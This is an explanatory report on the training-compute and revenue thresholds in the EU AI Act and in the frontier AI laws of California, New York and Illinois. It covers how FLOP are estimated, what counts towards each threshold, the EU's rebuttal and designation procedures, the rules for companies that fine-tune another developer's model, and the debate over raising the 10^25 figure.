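# Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws, and how one treaty threshold would fit them

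## How laws measure a frontier AI model: training compute, cost and revenue

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted its version in June 2024 as a chapter of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All four laws use numerical thresholds to single out a small group of developers. The main measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the three states' threshold is 10^26. The states also consider revenue, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

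Frontier AI models are foundation models, which the EU calls general-purpose AI models. Developers train them on broad data, and they can do many different tasks, unlike a program built only to read X-rays or filter spam.

### Counting operations

JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as one basic calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Floating point is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Frontier AI laws use the FLOP as a total, while chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes the legal thresholds as operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled;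 on that analogy, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For a language model, two quantities give a good estimate. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets. The tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that the model processes during training. For every token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change. This backward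 pass costs about twice as much, or four operations per parameter. Together that makes six, and so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13), or 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold. With 500 billion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens, training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold. The second model has five times the parameters and twice the training text, so it needs ten times the compute. Small models fall far below both thresholds. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the same formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

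Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. The formula includes only these active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, counts as a 100-billion-parameter model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, checks the estimate against Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose developer, Meta, published the necessary details. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A fuller calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. An error of that size matters only to a developer very close to a threshold.

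The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the seconds they ran and by the share of peak speed they reached in practice, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models. For example, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, passes 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. The developer xAI had a cluster of that size in July 2024.

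Neither method specifies which operations to count. Most of the computing has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run on general text. Shorter stages then improve particular skills or behaviour. Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count only pre-training, since the later stages usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice is now dated, because the later stages can account for more. Erben and colleagues put them at roughly 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and recommended applying the formula to each training phase and adding up the results.

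### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for compute as a legal measure, when the EU had just agreed its threshold and a US executive order was still in force. They argued from a series of correlations. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Lower error tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to someone who means harm and because more people come to rely on it. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

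Lawmakers preferred training compute to the better proxies for practical reasons, above all timing. A developer has to book chips and budget for a training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A law that requires a developer to guard a model against theft during training, or to assess its dangers before release, needs a measure that is available by then. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company that learns early that a law covers it has time to prepare.

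Compute is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less useful in general, but cutting the training compute makes the model worse unless the developer uses better methods. Methods do improve, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to reach high capability while staying under a training compute threshold.

Outsiders can partly check a developer's figure for training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report that without seeing the model or its data. Regulators can also ask for estimates based on both parameters and hardware, and investigate where the two disagree. This advantage is still mostly potential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

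Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, and that the results of that study should determine which safety measures a developer must take. They compared this filter with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A year later, Erben and colleagues still judged compute the best measure available before release, though they found that its link to capability had weakened.

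### Tests on the model, the project and the company

A compute threshold tests the model itself, so the result doesn't depend on who trained it or how much they paid. Legislators have combined it with two tests that do depend on these facts, one based on training cost and the other on the developer's revenue.

A cost test measures how much the computing for a particular model cost. At any given time, cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, on what they called optimistic assumptions about chip rental. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used rounder figures of $10 million and $100 million. But the number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed cost threshold corresponds to an ever larger model. A cost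 test also needs accounting rules that a compute test does not, since a company that owns its chips and one that rents them can calculate different costs for the same run.

Michigan's H.B. 4668 uses cost alone as its test, with no compute threshold. The bill, still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous twelve months.

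A revenue test applies to the company, whatever the size of its model. It is meant to match the legal burden to the company's resources. Bommasani and colleagues advised against general tests of company size in AI law because small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek did in their example, and large firms in other industries may only be trying out AI. The three state laws avoid the second problem by applying the revenue test only to developers that also meet the compute test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under them unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The laws only partly avoid the first problem, because a developer that crosses the compute threshold with little revenue has some duties but not the heaviest ones.

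Bommasani and colleagues classify these measures differently, counting compute as a kind of cost. Separating the two makes the laws easier to understand, because New York replaced its cost test with a revenue test without changing its compute figure.

### Triggers and presumptions

Two laws could use the same number but give it different legal force. The American state laws cover any developer that has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, even if evidence shows that the model is mediocre or harmless. The revenue test works the same way for the heavier duties.

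EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the category that brings the strictest duties for such models. The provider may contest this with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The provider bears the burden of proof. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the procedure to one in the EU's Digital Markets Act that lets a large platform dispute its designation as a "gatekeeper", and suggests that legislators may have included it because so little was known about the risks peculiar to very capable models.

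With a trigger, a developer can tell from its own records whether it is over the line, and the regulator can dispute only the count. JOLT Digest defends bright lines for this reason, arguing that a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too unsure of where they stood. But a presumption allows mistakes to be corrected, at least for models above the line, which a trigger does not. It also fits the idea of an initial filter better. However, it requires the regulator to judge capabilities case by case, which is the difficult work that a simple number was supposed to postpone.

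### Where the two numbers came from

A prominent policy paper of July 2023 gave 10^26 operations as an example of a compute threshold before any government used the figure. It suggested, as one simple approach, treating any foundation model above some amount of compute as potentially dangerous. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made 10^26 the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The order also set a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, based on speed, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

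EU negotiators were working on their own rules for general-purpose models in the same months, and CSIS describes the American order as a benchmark for them. They considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 and had settled on 10^25 by the political agreement of 8 December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the likely aim was to catch models as advanced as the best of the time. The choice drew opposing criticisms. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high the day after the deal, since to his knowledge it covered only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two others. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in March 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected. The two views are compatible, because Hacker was counting the models of 2023 and Clark was looking ahead. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold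 a year, and at that rate it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months.

State Senator Scott Wiener brought the American threshold of 10^26 operations to California in February 2024, when he introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 100 million dollars bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was the stricter of the two, and falling prices would have widened the gap every year. Lower thresholds applied to a developer that fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing covered model. The cost threshold was 10 million dollars, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the compute threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations, while CSIS gives 10^25. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might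 prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

State laws still use the compute figure, though neither the order nor the bill is in force. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator that kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and so does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

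| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue test, for the heaviest duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | more than 10^25 FLOP | none | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than $500 million | 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

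## The EU AI Act: a rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can place a general-purpose model in the AI Act's strictest category even if the model never reached the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption. Article 51 contains the classification rules, Article 52 the procedure, and Annex XIII the criteria for decisions on individual models.

### How Article 51 classifies a model

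Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not read this as a fixed level of ability. The standard moves with the technology, so the best model of 2023 would not meet it today.

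Comparing a new model with the most advanced ones requires technical tools and benchmarks, which the Commission had not yet specified when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The second paragraph of Article 51 provides a simpler test, under which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as one of several ways to approximate capability and the threshold as an initial one. The European Commission's Q&A document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies and cost tens of millions of euros to train.

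In principle, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP counts as having systemic risk as soon as it matches the most advanced models, without any decision by the Commission, but its developer has no official test for whether it does. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only two events trigger the duty to notify, which are crossing the compute threshold and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Other triggers would need a further legal act. For now, a model below the threshold is likely to enter the category only if the Commission designates it.

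Article 51 has no revenue test. It applies equally to a start-up with no paying customers and a company with revenue of 100 billion euros if each has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Revenue affects only the size of a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

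The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the guidelines, this includes offering a model through a web interface or phone app, and using it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others. A developer outside the EU that supplies a model to another company can avoid becoming its provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the other company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

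### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
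- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on market impact has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact when a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This is the closest the Act comes to a test of commercial size, but it counts the business users of one model, whether or not they pay, rather than a whole company's revenue. The presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model.

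If 12,000 European firms use a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold, the Act presumes that the model's market impact is high. But the model has no systemic-risk status until the Commission has weighed the other criteria and designated it. A consumer app with 50 million European users and no business accounts would not trigger the presumption, though the Commission could still consider its number of end-users.

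Reach matters because some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of bias, which becomes systemic when a model is widely used, and proposes a way to measure reach. Capability can matter just as much. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions about the Act that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII without new legislation.

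### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the requirement or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second date usually comes first, because developers plan their computing in advance. Under the guidelines, a provider should therefore estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, and notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's development.

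The Commission learns from such early notice that a large model is coming, but little about what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues suggested three notices: one three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

A provider that contests the classification presents its arguments with the notification. It has to show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it is not among the most advanced. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advise adding details of the model's architecture, size, data and training methods. The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption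 into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider starts with a better case for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 8 × 10^25.

A provider may also accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, safeguards that the provider has built or plans to build do not count towards this argument, because the risk they are meant to reduce still exists.

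The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

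The law firm DLA Piper considers the presumption hard to rebut, since a provider may have to show that abilities which sometimes emerge unexpectedly have not appeared and will not. It also notes that the criteria give the Commission wide discretion. But as the most advanced models improve, a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations falls further behind them, which strengthens its provider's case. The word "exceptionally" still fits a procedure for a few unusual models better than one that most newcomers above the threshold could use successfully.

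Providers of designated models have a separate right to ask for reassessment, starting six months after the designation. They must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, they must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption and has since become outdated.

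The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, without disclosing trade secrets. It has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list, any designation or any accepted rebuttal. Claims on secondary websites that it has designated particular models are weak evidence unless they cite a Commission decision. Providers may well have sent notifications that are not public, since the Commission keeps much of the information it receives confidential.

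### What counts towards 10^25

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines generalize this, so a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will enforce the Act based on this reading.

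Later training stages therefore count in full. So does the compute an AI model uses to generate training data for another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for data the provider discards. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because it could not have found the ten without generating the rest. If the provider merges existing models or starts from another model's parameters, the compute that produced those parameters also counts.

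Several large items stay out of the total:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- exploratory research and failed experiments, even when the staff learned something useful from them
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training
- the training of the "parent" in distillation, the technique of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one
- repeated calculations that a computer performs only to save memory.

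The exclusion for distillation has the largest effect on which models are covered. Suppose a developer has a parent model that took 10^26 operations to train. The developer uses 3 × 10^24 operations to generate private training data with the parent and 4 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with ten times the threshold. The guidelines' annex expressly lists the training of parent models among the compute that providers need not include, but DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently and advises that a distilled model's total must include the compute of the original.

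Industry objected to the rule on synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that developers rarely use all of a generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the parts they keep. The final guidelines avoid the second problem by counting everything that went into the selection. Erben and colleagues worried more about the exclusions. A log of chip use records the number of operations a cluster performed but not their purpose, so a provider that wants to exclude an auxiliary model may have to run it on separate machines. They also warned that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that technically comply with it.

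The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after release. A model released with 9 × 10^24 operations of training would exceed 10^25 after another 1.1 × 10^24, about an eighth of the original amount.

Providers may use either of the usual methods, chip records or the formula based on parameters and tokens, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves the whole margin under the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so switching to the faster low-precision formats of newer chips does not reduce the total.

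### The lower line at 10^23

A developer must determine whether its model is general-purpose before asking whether it has systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model qualitatively, as one that displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. To make this definition easier to apply, the Commission added an indicator. It considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

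The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical of the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble. The Commission's eight examples of such models used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft set the figure at 10^22, but the Commission dropped several models below 10^23 from its examples as unrepresentative, because universities and other non-commercial groups had trained them only for research.

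A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the indicator's compute level and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A smaller model can still qualify as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The indicator's compute count is narrower than the one for systemic risk, since it includes only compute that directly changes the model's parameters and so excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

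EU law has two compute thresholds a factor of one hundred apart. The upper one is in the Act itself, while the lower one exists only in guidelines that the Commission can revise or withdraw on its own. Between the two, developers of free and open-source models get some exemptions, which they lose once a model has systemic risk.

### Companies that modify another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

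Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases its parameters. Company B trains the model further on legal and medical texts, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The threshold for B to become the provider of the modified model is one third of A's compute, or 2 × 10^25 operations, and B has used only a quarter of that. If B had used 2.5 × 10^25, it would have become the provider. The Commission would presume that the modified model, like the original, had high-impact capabilities, and B would have to notify the Commission.

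If B does not know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace A's actual compute with the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which B's 5 × 10^24 operations now exceed. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is one third of 10^23. Any original above 10^25 has a true limit higher than the fallback, so not knowing the figure always gives the company that modifies such a model a lower limit. B therefore has reason to look for A's parameter and token counts and calculate the total itself.

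The Commission preferred a limit relative to the original model's compute because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission accepted that few modifications currently reach one third of the original compute and described the rule as forward-looking. DLA Piper doubts that compute is a good guide here because it has seen companies quickly change what an open model can do, using small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change, which is the underlying test, so such a company could still count as a provider.

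The rules are less settled for a model that starts just below 10^25. If its developer used 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 3 × 10^24, the addition is more than one third of the original compute and the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The industry submission criticised a draft rule that would have added the two figures, because it could make a small firm the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final guidelines have no such rule in their section on modifications, but their annex still counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a provider builds on, which would lead to the same result in this example.

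### How the Commission can change the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) directs it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission may raise or lower the number, and may also supplement the benchmarks and indicators. A revenue test would be hard to fit within that power because it measures the company, not the state of the art in models, so adding one would probably require the ordinary legislative procedure.

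Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force at the end of the period, or it can do so sooner if both say they will not object. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

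### The dispute over raising the threshold

Before the rules applied, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria by 2 August 2025, in a paper dated 20 January of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies. The industry submission proposed 10^26 by the same August deadline, arguing that 10^25 had begun to include less capable models than the legislators intended. It also proposed letting developers choose a test based on capabilities instead of compute.

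Some experts who worry about the risks of advanced AI also supported a revision. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, among those who wanted to revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already allowed rebuttals, so they were probably asking for a procedure that providers could use more easily.

Erben and colleagues made the most detailed case for raising the threshold to 10^26, in a study that does not represent the Commission's position. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and expected 10^25 to cover far more by 2026, including older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They were mainly concerned about the regulator's capacity, because each model above the threshold may need expert evaluation. This concern has some merit, since the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan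 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training runs, for example at one tenth of their compute.

The Act's wording supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires thresholds that reflect the state of the art. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that was right in December 2023 would have to rise 64-fold, to about 6 × 10^26, to be equally selective in December 2026, so even 10^26 would be too low.

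The main argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that a model does not become safer because a competitor has trained a better one. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, and Erben and colleagues acknowledged that this could justify lowering the threshold to keep covering a given level of ability. They preferred not to, because a lower threshold would cover many old models and because they thought society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. How well society has adapted is hard to measure, so it is a weak basis for a specific number.

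If the threshold is too low, providers of harmless models have a reason to rebut the presumption, whereas if it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models below it and designate them one by one. Erben and colleagues regarded designation as a safety net that makes a higher threshold acceptable, but a small unit may struggle to watch every model below 10^26 FLOP. A stable threshold also helps developers, who plan large training runs months ahead.

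Others object to relying on a single number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the compute thresholds as one-dimensional and a departure from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act. The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six outside studies on how to classify models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Another of these studies proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly. It takes existing models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks and uses a statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce them to a few numbers that describe overall capability. The Commission could then compare a model with the most advanced ones on that scale. This approach would follow the Act's definition more closely than compute does, but a benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it.

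The Commission has considered changing the threshold but has not committed to doing so. It intended to brief the member states on its plans in September 2025. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not promised an update, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 51 unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have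 changed it by delegated act since.

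## California's SB 53: 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars of revenue

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies automatically to anyone who meets a few definitions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot bring an individual model under the law if it falls below the compute threshold.

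### Who is a frontier developer

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with integers instead of floating-point numbers. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that can only forecast the weather would therefore fall outside the Act, even if it were trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

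A "frontier developer" is a person, which includes a company, who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The intention clause covers unfinished training runs. A company that starts a run and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, even if it needs weeks to reach 10^26. A company that plans to use 8 × 10^25 is not, but it becomes one if it decides halfway through to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^26.

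Under the enacted text of SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer only after starting to train a frontier model, so a company that has only reserved chips for a future training run has no duties yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a frontier developer more broadly, as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute.

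Early status also has a limited effect, because most of the duties concern frontier models, and the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. When a company trains its first such model, these duties arguably do not apply until the run passes the threshold. The whistleblower rules are an exception, because they protect employees who report dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer is working on.

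A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year.

None of these definitions depends on where the developer is based or where it offers the model, so a company in Texas or China can meet them as well as one in San Francisco. California may struggle to enforce the Act against a company that does no business in the state. Universities and non-profit organisations are not exempt.

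The duties divide as follows:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules.
- **A large frontier developer** must also publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use and give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

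The revenue test also determines whom the state can fine. The Act's civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with 400 million dollars of revenue that fails to report a serious incident has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek that penalty. Whistleblowers can sue a frontier developer regardless of its revenue.

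A company that qualifies as a frontier developer for one model keeps its obligations for that model even if its later use of compute falls below the threshold, according to *California SB 53*, a compliance guide on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

### What counts towards 10^26

The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Since the Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, that compute most naturally counts too.

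These later stages can decide whether the Act covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. A model can also cross the threshold after release. If it starts at 7.5 × 10^25 operations and receives three updates of 10^25 each, it passes 10^26 with the third update.

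The clause is one sentence long, and the Act doesn't mention synthetic data, failed experiments, auxiliary models or an acceptable margin of error, all of which the European Commission's guidelines cover. The Act's wording suggests that compute used to generate training data with another model doesn't count, because that is neither training nor modifying the model itself. But the Act only lists what the total "shall include", so the list may not be complete. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 to generate private data for it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's method and probably 8 × 10^25 under California's. Two jurisdictions with the same 10^26 threshold could therefore disagree about whether the model exceeds it.

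California also has less information to check a developer's count. The Act doesn't require developers to notify the state when they pass 10^26 FLOP, and the transparency report doesn't have to give a compute figure. If a developer above the threshold published nothing, outsiders would have to estimate its compute from chip purchases or model size to tell that it had broken the law.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

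Many companies download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further. The Act doesn't make clear whether they must count the compute the original developer used.

On a broad reading, a developer that modifies another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original. The statute counts the original training run together with later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and does not require that the same developer carried out both. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, concludes that the statute seems to call for this cumulative count. The compliance guide on JD Supra tells companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also describes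 the count as cumulative, in wording that could apply to either a developer's own earlier model or someone else's.

The definition of a frontier developer somewhat supports a narrower reading, because it depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads a finished model has used only the compute for its own changes. But the definition also refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting clause, so the text alone doesn't establish which reading is correct.

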